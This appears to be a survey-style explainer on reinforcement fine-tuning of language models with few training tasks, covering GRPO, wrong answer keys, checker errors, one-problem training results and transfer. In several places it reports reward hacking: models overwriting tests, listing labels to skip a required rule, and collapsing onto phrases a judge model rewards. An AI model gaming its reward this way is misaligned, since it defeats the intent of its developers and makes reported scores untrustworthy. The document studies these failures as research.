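# Reinforcement fine-tuning on very few tasks: wrong rewards, existing abilities and what generalizes

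## What is reinforcement fine-tuning on a few tasks, and how can its reward be wrong?

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts an already trained language model to a particular kind of work. The model answers a question many times, an automatic grader scores each answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model on fixed correct answers. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with an answer key or running a program against tests, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors.

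RLVR typically uses thousands of training problems, but it also runs on a few dozen, or even one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on a single problem and matched the benchmark score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. It seems unlikely that one problem could teach that much mathematics, so the training may mainly bring out abilities the model already had. With so few problems, a mistake in grading one of them can also shape most of what the model learns. Nearly all the controlled evidence on this comes from small open models doing mathematics. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from Qwen, Alibaba's open family, and the trained models rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters.

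### One training step

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a question paired with a verifier, which turns an answer into a reward. The verifier may be an answer checker, a test suite or another language model acting as judge. In each training step, a task is drawn and the model writes several complete answers to it, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. The verifier gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring rollouts more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable.

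The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same question. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, rollout $i$ gets the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A positive advantage makes that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

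Suppose the model writes eight rollouts and one passes. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875}$, about 0.33. The successful rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.125)/0.33$, about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. With four passes, the advantages would be +1 and −1. With seven passes, the one failure would get −2.65. Each rollout with the rarer outcome always gets an advantage of larger magnitude. If the one "success" is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, its advantage is still +2.65, because the formula uses only the rewards.

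When all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight pass. Some training recipes discard such groups, including the one in *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Such groups can make up most of a run. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight will contain no success.

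This arithmetic is behind some of the advice that commercial providers give. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide warns that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve this way, and that a model already at the maximum score has nothing to gain. AWS's *Preparing data for RFT on Amazon Nova 2* recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning when the baseline reward is 0%, and reconsidering whether to use reinforcement fine-tuning at all when it is above 95%. Partial credit reduces the problem, because eight imperfect answers will rarely all get the same score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends a smooth score over a pass/fail score for roughly this reason.

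### Few tasks, many rollouts

Fine-tuning on a few tasks can still involve a lot of training. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of their single problem and sampled eight rollouts per copy, or 1,024 rollouts per step. After 1,400 steps, the model had written more than 1.4 million answers to that problem.

Independent information about which answers are good stays scarce even with many rollouts. A million rollouts can measure very precisely how the model's answers score against one answer key, but they don't show whether the key is right. The number of verifiers therefore matters as well as the number of tasks. He and colleagues generated about 16,000 training problems from 418 small programs, each of which both creates problems and checks the answers. On average, about 38 problems share one checker, so a bug in that checker would affect all of them.

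### Where the reward goes wrong

A reward is misspecified when what earns it differs from what the designer wants. A pass/fail reward can be wrong in two ways. A false negative is a good answer that earns nothing, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2" and the checker compares characters. A false positive is a bad answer that earns the reward, such as a program that crashes on an empty list but passes because no test includes one.

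The most obvious place for a mistake is the answer key. One of the problems that Wang and colleagues used for single-problem training asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70, but the key has 12.8. Before any training, their model (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 samples and 12.8 in 6.3%. An exact comparison with the key rewards only the less accurate answer. If exactly one answer in a group of eight is 12.8, that wrong answer gets the +2.65 from the worked example above. Faulty keys are not rare. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and that 62% of a sample of database-query tasks had annotation errors.

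Even with a correct answer key, a checker can reject a correct answer because it is written in a different form. An audit by Xin (2026), which the survey describes, rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Rule-based checkers of this kind seldom accept a wrong mathematical answer, so their errors are mostly false negatives.

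Test suites for code tend to make the opposite error, accepting incorrect programs, because a program only has to pass the tests that someone wrote. Rajan (2026), also in the survey, used an automated attacker to search for incorrect patches that would still pass on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The attacker found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

Language models used as judges also make errors. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one study in the survey found that a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some judge models also approve a response containing only a colon.

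The verifier can also work exactly as written but check the wrong thing. In a logic benchmark that Helff and colleagues (2026) studied, the model was supposed to work out a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the model assigned to the examples. RLVR-trained models often skipped the rule and listed the labels one by one, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Similarly, a right answer reached by faulty reasoning counts as a false positive only if the designer wanted sound reasoning rather than just right answers. If the model can edit files, it may also be able to overwrite the tests. Raising the measured reward by means the designer did not intend is called reward hacking.

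A separate distinction is between random and systematic errors. An error is random if it occurs regardless of what the answer contains, as when a grading server times out on one answer in twenty and records a zero. An error is systematic if it recurs for the same kind of answer. For example, Xin's audit found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct value is 10,000 or more. The sail problem's key is also systematically wrong, since 12.8 passes every time. Training can make the model produce or avoid whatever triggers a systematic error, but it can't do the same for random errors because they don't depend on the answer. Error rates alone, including summaries of them such as Youden's J, don't capture this difference.

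### Who trains on so few tasks

Customers of commercial fine-tuning services are one group that may train on only a few tasks. OpenAI suggests starting with "several dozen" to a few hundred examples, and accepts up to 50,000. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* describes roughly the smallest job the service would run, with 14 training inputs and 6 for validation. Microsoft (2026) recommends starting with 10 to 100 samples. AWS requires at least 100 training and 100 evaluation examples for its Nova 2 models, and its *Prepare data for open-weight models* gives a range of 100 to 20,000 for models with downloadable weights. AWS advises customers to start with these minimums so that they can find bugs in the reward function before scaling up.

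According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access to its self-serve platform on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini, the only model its guide lists for reinforcement fine-tuning, to shut down on October 23, 2026. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documentation lists o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5.

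Many of the intended uses are in specialist fields, where graded cases are expensive. OpenAI lists assigning medical billing codes, finding passages that support a legal claim, tax analysis, and wiring up verification components in chip design. Microsoft points to DraftWise, a legal start-up that used the method for drafting and reviewing contracts. OpenAI also asks that qualified experts, working independently, agree on the right answer to each case. This makes the reward more reliable, but each case takes the time of several experts, which partly explains why the datasets stay small.

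Other researchers train a model on a single hard problem to solve that problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, separately on each of several open problems in mathematics, programming and biology. A run had 50 steps of 512 rollouts, 25,600 in all, and cost about $500. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where smaller bounds are better, the run reached 0.380876, compared with 0.380924 for the best earlier AI result. In *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a model with only 8 billion parameters improved the best-known bounds on two open problems, one of them about packing circles.

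Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, these runs aim to find a single record-setting answer. Nobody needs the trained model afterwards, and its average answer can be poor. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore replaced GRPO with an objective that weights rollouts by the exponential of their reward, so that the best few dominate the update. They also reused earlier solutions as starting points, so one task produced many different prompts. A flawed reward is probably easier to catch here than in a commercial run, because there is one final solution to inspect, whereas a company that deploys a fine-tuned model has to worry about every answer it will give later. The team had experts or competition organisers review their solutions.

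### Elicitation and amplified errors

Elicitation means making a behaviour more frequent that the model could already produce before training. To test for it, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that is right 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@8 of about 34% and a pass@64 of about 96%. If training raises its pass@1 to 90%, the model has become far more reliable at something it could already do with enough attempts. However, a high pass@64 can also come from lucky guesses, especially when the answer is a small whole number or one of four options.

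Reinforcement fine-tuning can elicit an existing behaviour and amplify a grading error at the same time, because elicitation concerns whether the behaviour was there before training, while amplification of an error concerns whether the verifier was right to reward it. Gupta and Joshi discuss an idealised analysis which shows that GRPO raises the probability of success above its starting level, and they note that this result holds for any pass/fail reward. The algorithm therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

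Training can reinforce an exploit only if it appears in some rollout, so the easiest exploits to learn are things the model already does occasionally. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose experiment appears in the survey, trained a model against a judge that gave credit for phrases that merely introduce an argument. By the end, 94.26% of its outputs were the words "Thought Process:", which any language model can write without training. Similarly, in the smaller case of the sail problem, the model answered 12.8 in 6.3% of its samples before training. A run that raised this to 100% would both elicit an existing behaviour and amplify an error in the answer key.

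## What happens when a model is trained on one problem?

Wang and colleagues ran most of their single-problem experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The best single problem they found, a geometry question, raised the model's score on MATH500 (a set of 500 competition problems) from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems in their pool gave almost the same result, 73.6% and 35.9%. Training on the sail problem alone gave 72.8% and 35.0%. Training on the sail and geometry problems together gave 74.8% and 36.6%, and that average is close to the 36.7% from the 7,500-problem MATH training set.

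These figures overstate the gains a little. The team saved a copy of the model every 20 steps, for up to 2,000 steps, and reported the copy with the best average on the six benchmarks, so the same test scores were used both to choose the copy and to measure its gain. The training software also stores the model at a higher numerical precision, and that change alone raised the untrained model's average from 17.6% to 19.6%. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain an 18-point rise, and both also apply to the 1,209-problem run. But a difference of about a point between training on one problem and training on 1,209 means very little.

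### Choosing the problem

To rank the problems, the team first trained the model on the whole pool for 500 steps and recorded its accuracy on each problem in every pass. They then sorted the problems by how much that accuracy varied. A problem whose accuracy varied a lot must have produced mixed results at some stage, which GRPO needs to learn. The sail problem ranked first and the geometry problem 13th. The team acknowledge that one-problem training doesn't save any computation when the problem is chosen this way, because the ranking requires a full training run.

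The sail problem is not hard. Before taking the cube root, the solver only has to find the constant (1/256) in a formula that links pressure to the sail's area and the wind speed. The untrained model usually got that far, and its answers varied only at the last step, so it had almost no new mathematics to learn from this problem.

### Rising test scores after training accuracy levels off

When a model trained on one problem, its training accuracy approached 100% before step 100, but its test scores kept rising long afterwards. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. The model trained on the sail problem had made about 80% of its total improvement on the six-benchmark average by step 100, and it gained another 3.4 points by step 1,540. The model trained on the geometry problem gained 9.9 points between step 500 and step 2,000, more than half of its total improvement.

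With large training sets, by contrast, test scores tend to stop improving while training accuracy is still rising. In the 1,209-problem run, training accuracy was still rising at step 2,000, but test scores had stopped improving by about step 1,000. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a similar run, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes over the MATH training set. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while its MATH500 score stayed near 72%.

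The one-problem model eventually overfit, but only after more than a million rollouts. Around step 1,300 of the sail run, it began writing longer solutions to the sail problem in varied styles. By step 1,860, its answers to that problem were mostly multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. At that step, it still scored 74% on MATH500 and gave readable answers to test questions. On one cubic equation, it tried a different method than it had at step 1,300. It also used the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" more often on test questions late in training, whereas the model trained on 1,209 problems used them slightly less often over time.

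The checker grades only the final answer, so gibberish around a correct calculation does not lower the model's reward. The overfitting seems to have been limited to the one prompt that the model saw during training.

### Why training doesn't stop at 100%

A model that solved the sail problem every time would stop learning from it, because GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout in a group passes. The training recipe prevents this with an entropy term, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely over possible next words. The more varied text contains occasional mistakes, which keep accuracy a little below 100%.

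Training can continue as long as accuracy is slightly below 100%. Suppose 1% of rollouts fail. About 10 of the 128 groups in a step will then contain a failure, usually just one, and that failure gets a large negative advantage. In effect, the run keeps correcting rare mistakes. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the reward-driven part of the gradient stayed above zero after step 100. Without the entropy term, test scores improved little beyond step 150. Adding it raised the six-benchmark average by 2.3 points, and sampling the rollouts more randomly added another 0.8.

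This explains why there is still a gradient, but not why following it helps on other problems. The team conjectures that the solved problem acts as a check on exploration. The entropy term pushes the model to try new ways of reasoning, and the reward penalises any that lead to a wrong answer on the problem it could already solve. The ways of reasoning that remain may be somewhat better in general. The team didn't test this directly, and the reward on a single problem can only penalise reasoning that gets that problem wrong.

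They did test which parts of the training objective matter, by switching them on and off with the sail problem:

| Terms in the training objective | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Weight decay and KL penalty, no reward | 39.0 |
| Entropy only, no reward | 63.4 |
| Reward (policy gradient) only | 71.8 |
| Reward and weight decay | 71.4 |
| Reward, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8 |
| All four | 74.8 |
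| Reward and entropy | 75.6 |

Neither weight decay, which pulls the model's weights towards zero, nor the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point, made much difference. The late improvement on test data therefore probably has a different cause from "grokking", which it resembles. In grokking, a network memorises its training data and then, much later, suddenly generalises, but this depends heavily on regularisers such as weight decay.

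The reward term alone produced most of the improvement. The added benefit of entropy is less certain, because a score near 73% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points. The 63.4% from entropy without any reward is harder to attribute to sampling error. The model reached that score within the first 20 steps, after which its output became random text. The team suspects that the gain mostly reflects better-formatted answers.

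### How much the choice of problem matters

Wang and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 14 problems. For 12 of them, the best checkpoint scored between 64.0% and 74.4% on MATH500. The other two were a problem with a wrong answer key (54.0%) and one that was too hard (45.0%), and the model almost never earned a reward on either.

Neither a problem's variance ranking nor its subject predicted well how much training on it would help. The problem ranked last of 1,209 gave 72.2%, while those ranked fourth and seventh gave 65.6% and 64.0%. On the number theory questions in MATH500, training on a number theory problem gave 66.1%, but training on a precalculus problem gave 82.3%. Accuracy generally peaked later in training for the stronger problems, at step 1,860 for the sail problem compared with step 20 for the weaker number theory problem.

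One experiment suggests that a useful problem needs several steps of reasoning. The team trained the model on only the hardest part of the sail problem, "Calculate the cube root of 2,048". Its average score on six benchmarks was 30.0%, compared with 35.0% after training on the full problem and 28.7% after training with a reward that checks only whether the answer is in a readable format. The team's explanation, that the longer problem lets the model vary its reasoning more, seems plausible but rests on a single comparison.

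### Other models

The close match between one problem and 1,209 is specific to certain models. The table gives six-benchmark averages from Wang and colleagues, with the sail problem as the single task:

| Model | Untrained | 1 task | 4 tasks | 16 tasks | 1,209 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | – | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
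| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | – | 19.8 |

On the two mathematics models, training on one problem produced about 95% and 87% of the full set's improvement. It produced 65% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model, and 59% on the distilled model, which had learned from long solutions written by DeepSeek's R1. The distilled model started to get worse after about 100 steps on one problem, but kept improving for longer with four or 16. Sixteen problems recovered at least 90% of the full gain on every model with a reported average. The choice of problem may explain part of the shortfall with one problem, since problems were ranked using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's training history rather than the other models' own.

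The Llama result can't show that one problem is enough, because RLVR barely worked on this model with any number of problems. One problem nearly matched the full set, and two problems beat it with 21.0%, but the full set added only 2.3 points. Almost every Llama run also began to deteriorate before step 200.

Later work extends the result to larger and newer models, with one clear failure. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, wrote a new training problem that combines biology, chemistry and physics. It asks how many photons of a given wavelength it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. They compared training on this problem with training on about 8,000 MATH problems:

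| Model | Training | MATH500 (%) | Multiple-choice average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 68.6 | 29.6 |
| | 1 problem | 76.0 | 38.8 |
| | 8,000 problems | 77.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 58.8 | 26.7 |
| | 1 problem | 73.2 | 37.3 |
| | 8,000 problems | 79.8 | 18.8 |
| OctoThinker-8B | None | 8.6 | 0.2 |
| | 1 problem | 14.0 | 26.2 |
| | 8,000 problems | 73.0 | 25.2 |

OctoThinker-8B is a Llama model with extra training on long reasoning texts. Training on eight thousand problems made it competent at mathematics, but training on one problem did not. The single problem did raise its multiple-choice average from 0.2%, but that starting score is far below what guessing would achieve, so most of the gain probably comes from learning to give answers in a form the grader can parse. This result fits the idea that one-problem training mostly draws on what a model can already do, and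 so should fail when the model starts out weak.

The DNA problem's answer key is also wrong. The key is 2, but the correct answer is 3, because by the problem's own constants, breaking the 30 bonds takes $9.963 \times 10^{-19}$ joules and two photons supply only $9.939 \times 10^{-19}$. Li and colleagues had taken the key from answers on which several strong models agreed. As with the sail problem, training on this one rewards a slightly wrong answer and still raises test scores.

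### Transfer beyond mathematics

Wang and colleagues also tested their mathematics-trained models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Training on the geometry problem raised the score on the easier part from 48.0% to 55.8%, and on the harder part from 30.2% to 33.4%. Training on the sail problem raised the scores to 52.0% and 32.2%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered them to 42.2% and 29.9%. The team chose checkpoints by their mathematics scores, so selection did not inflate the ARC scores. The gain on the easier part is too large to be sampling noise. The gain on the harder part is weak evidence, because it is about three points on fewer than 1,200 questions and random guessing would score around 25%.

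Li and colleagues found the same pattern on a wider range of subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DNA problem and on the 8,000 MATH problems, with three runs of each. Training on MATH gave a slightly higher score on MATH500 (73.0% against 71.7%), but training on the DNA problem gave a higher average across all eight benchmarks (28.2% against 24.6%). On the full version of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the untrained model scored 30.3%, the MATH-trained model 31.7% and the model trained on the DNA problem 37.6%. A model trained on the sail problem scored 29.7%, so the gain depends on which problem is used.

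The single problem's apparent advantage comes partly from the larger set lowering scores. Training on 8,000 mathematics problems lowered Qwen3-8B's multiple-choice average from 26.7% to 18.8%, much as training on the 1,209 problems lowered the ARC scores. Perhaps a long run on varied mathematics questions moves a model further towards habits that suit only open-ended mathematics. A fairer test of whether one problem works better than thousands on tasks outside mathematics would include science questions in the larger set.

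Training on a single problem can also make a model worse. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on each of seven ordinary problems from the MATH set, one from each subject area. Six of them raised its MATH500 score to around 70%. The seventh, about the area of a stripe painted around a silo, left it at 26.6%, below the 54.8% it averaged over 64 attempts before this training.

### From one task to a thousand

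Most of the available evidence suggests that accuracy levels off early as the number of training tasks grows from one to a thousand. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8, 16, 128, 256 and 1,209 problems. Accuracy on MATH and Minerva, a set of university-level questions, was nearly the same for every training set of 16 or more problems and lower for the set of eight.

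That seems to conflict with the finding that one problem is enough for the same model. The most likely reason is that it matters more which problems are used when there are fewer of them. Wang and colleagues tried many single problems and featured the ones that worked best, so a problem picked at random shouldn't be expected to do as well. On the 7B model, they found that training on 16 randomly chosen problems gave an average of 40.2%, no better than the sail problem alone, while 16 chosen by the variance ranking gave 42.5%.

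Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, tried to choose problems more deliberately. They paired a hard problem, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in about one rollout in eight, with an easy one that it failed about one time in eight, so each group of rollouts tends to contain a rare success or a rare failure. Rare failures also keep the sail run going after it reaches 99% accuracy, but here the researchers select for such outcomes from the start. Compared with two problems chosen by variance, the pair raised pass@8 on the AIME 2025 competition from 16.8% to 22.2%. However, the hard problem came from AIME 2025 itself, which has 30 questions, so memorising its answer would account for 3.3 points of the 5.4-point gain. The improvement on a different competition, from 94.0% to 97.0% at pass@64, can't be explained by memorising that answer, but it is small.

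Outside competition mathematics, the number of tasks has less predictable effects. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, trained Qwen3-4B on computer-generated puzzles about counting, graphs and spatial positions. They used either easy puzzles or a mixture of difficulties, and kept the number of training steps fixed within each domain. Test accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

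| Training puzzles | Untrained | 100 tasks | 200 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

Training on 100 mixed puzzles worked as well as training on 500 easy ones for counting, and slightly better for spatial questions. Training on 100 easy counting puzzles collapsed. The validation reward peaked at 0.89 at step 150 and fell to 0.59 by step 300, while the gradient spiked to more than 850 times its normal size, and the model ended up worse than before training. The number of tasks alone can't explain this, because training on 100 mixed puzzles didn't collapse. The team ran each setting only once, so the collapse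 could be partly due to chance.

The declines at 500 tasks don't show that extra data hurts, either. The number of training steps was fixed, so the model saw each puzzle fewer times when the set was larger, and the mixed counting runs were still improving when training stopped. On graphs, the main obstacle was length. The grader couldn't extract a result from most answers, often because the model had reached its length limit before finishing, and more puzzles of the same kind don't fix that.

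A small training set therefore needs tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, studied tasks outside this range. Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO on the full set, it still solved fewer than a quarter of the 147 in eight attempts. Zhu and Han then added partial solutions, written by the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2, to 128 of these problems. Showing the model a quarter of the solution raised pass@8 on the 147 problems from 2.2% to 34.0%, which is enough to produce groups with both successes and failures.

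Training on the 128 problems while gradually withdrawing the hints raised the model's average over nine benchmarks from 36.8% to 47.3%. Ordinary training on all 2,000 problems reached 44.3%. Because the hints bring in knowledge from another model, this result doesn't show what a reward alone can do with 128 tasks. Training that draws on another model may also work with a single prompt. *ReSI-Math* (2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues in which one prompt recovered much of the benefit of on-policy distillation, where a stronger model guides the student on text the student has written.

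## How much of the gain is ability the model already had?

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B makes most of its one-problem gain even without a reward for correct answers. Wang and colleagues showed this with three controls, all using the sail problem. In the first, they rewarded the model whenever the checker could find a final answer in its output, right or wrong. The second was the entropy-only run already described. In the third, they did no training and instead put the sail problem and a solution written by the model itself in the prompt before each test question.

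| Treatment | MATH500 (%) | Six-benchmark average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Sail problem in the prompt, no training | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Entropy term only, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Reward for any readable answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Reward for matching the answer key | 72.8 | 35.0 |

Rewarding any readable answer, correct or not, produced 80% of the improvement on MATH500 and two thirds of that on the six-benchmark average. This format reward also produced most of the improvement with the full training set, where it reached 65.0% on MATH500, compared with 73.6% for the correctness reward.

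The untrained model has a lot of room for this kind of improvement. It puts a final answer in the required box on only 60% of MATH500 questions, and up to 40% of its responses end in repetition. Few of the unboxed responses contain a correct answer that the checker missed. When the team used another model, QwQ-32B, to look for correct answers anywhere in the output, the untrained model scored 35.8%, almost the same as the 36.0% it got from the checker. "Format correction" therefore mostly means learning to finish a solution and give a final answer.

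Prompting works even better on the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Putting the sail problem in the prompt raised its MATH500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, while training on that problem raised it to 79.2%. Its average across six benchmarks rose from 22.4% to 37.4% with prompting and to 40.2% with training, and the prompted model beat the trained one on three of the six. The choice of example matters here too, since Qwen's four official examples raised the 7B model's MATH500 score to only 59.2%.

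The starting scores may also be too low. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of the baselines in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including the one-example paper, were well below official or standardised results. Two other 2025 papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores about 64% on MATH500 before training. From that starting point, the gain from training on one problem would be about 15 points instead of 28.

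### What remains after format correction

In the conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues measure the gain beyond format correction by comparing training on one problem with training on the full set using the format reward. The gain is 8.6 points on MATH500 and 7.0 points on the six-benchmark average for the geometry problem, and 7.4 and 5.8 points for the sail problem.

A difference of 8.6 points on 500 questions is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be sampling noise in the test. But it comes from single training runs, and subtracting one score from another doesn't cleanly separate format from reasoning. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) cites evidence that rewarding readable answers can itself improve accuracy beyond format correction, in which case the subtraction removes too much. The format reward also didn't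 fully fix the format. On Minerva, the model trained with it on the full set boxed 89% of its answers, compared with 99% under the correctness reward, so part of the remaining difference there may still be formatting.

The timing of the gains gives a separate estimate. In the first 60 steps of the sail run, the share of MATH500 responses with a boxed answer rose from 60% to 97%, and accuracy rose from 36.0% to 69.8%. By step 1,860, accuracy had reached 74.0% even though the boxed share had slipped to 94%, so formatting can't easily explain the last four points of the gain.

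Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found the same order of events inside a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features that people can often interpret. Short GRPO training mainly strengthened features for arithmetic operators, mathematical delimiters and breaks between steps. When the team added those features to the untrained model's activity, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after training. The share that were correct in any format changed much less, but it rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when they continued training for another 2,000 steps. Longer training seems to add a modest improvement in reasoning after the formatting gains.

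### When the model starts out weak

If one-problem training mostly draws on existing ability, it should fail where that ability is missing. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Mirage or Method?* (2025) on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured each model's pass@k on mathematics and logic tests before training, then trained it for 300 steps on either mathematics problems or logic puzzles.

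Qwen was strong on mathematics and Llama was weak. Both did well on Operation and Counterfactual, two of the five parts of a reasoning benchmark called KOR-Bench. Both did badly on the other three parts and on SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of computer-generated puzzle. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with mathematics training for the MATH500 columns and puzzle training for the rest:

| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, Operation | Llama, SynLogic |
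|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| Full set, correct reward | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 | 21.0 |
| One problem, chosen by variance | 65.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 | 30.3 | 69.2 | 0.8 |
| One problem, chosen at random | 58.7 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.5 | 73.6 | 0.8 |
| Full set, random reward | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Full set, reward for incorrect answers | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 70.0 | 0.8 |
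| Full set, format reward | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 68.8 | 0.8 |

Training Qwen on one chosen problem produced about 80% of the full set's gain on MATH500 and 76% on Operation. On SynLogic, training on the full set raised accuracy by 41 points, while training on one problem did not raise it at all. Random and incorrect rewards also helped mostly where the model was already strong, and researchers still dispute why. The correct reward did best in every comparison.

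The same division appeared with other weak training signals. Rewarding Qwen for agreeing with its own majority answer gave 69.4% on MATH500, nearly as good as the correct reward, but only 2.8% on SynLogic. Training only on failed rollouts gave 68.7% and 1.5%, respectively. Training only on successful rollouts reached 24.8% on SynLogic, so the model needed examples of success on unfamiliar puzzles. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports a similar limit when a model is trained on one problem at a time with rewards it generates itself. The model's top answer switched between wrong and right on only three of the 25 problems tested.

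Wu and colleagues also checked whether Qwen had memorised the tests. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, Qwen completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, which suggests that it had seen many of the questions before. It never did this for Operation questions, but training on one problem also worked there, so memorised test questions can't explain all of the gain.

However, prior ability doesn't predict every result. Qwen was supposedly strong on Counterfactual, but training on one chosen puzzle only raised its score from 17.2% to 38.4%, compared with 79.6% for the full set. Random rewards also raised its score on SynLogic, where it was weak, to 10.2%. Llama's failure on mathematics is hard to interpret, because even training on the full set with correct rewards added only six points.

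In the one-puzzle run on SynLogic, the puzzle chosen by variance was to find the missing digits in an equation, and Qwen never solved it during training. Every reward was zero, so Qwen had nothing to learn from. This explains the failure more simply than weak transfer does. Qwen's Operation score still rose by 42 points in this run, and that can't be because it learned to solve the puzzle.

A follow-up experiment tested transfer properly, using two puzzles that the models could sometimes solve. In the first, the models had to sort words by an altered alphabet, and Qwen succeeded in 5 of 16 attempts and Llama in 3. In the second, they had to find errors in a bracket-matching argument, and each model succeeded once in 16 attempts. Both models learned both puzzles within a few dozen training steps and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on the other types in SynLogic.

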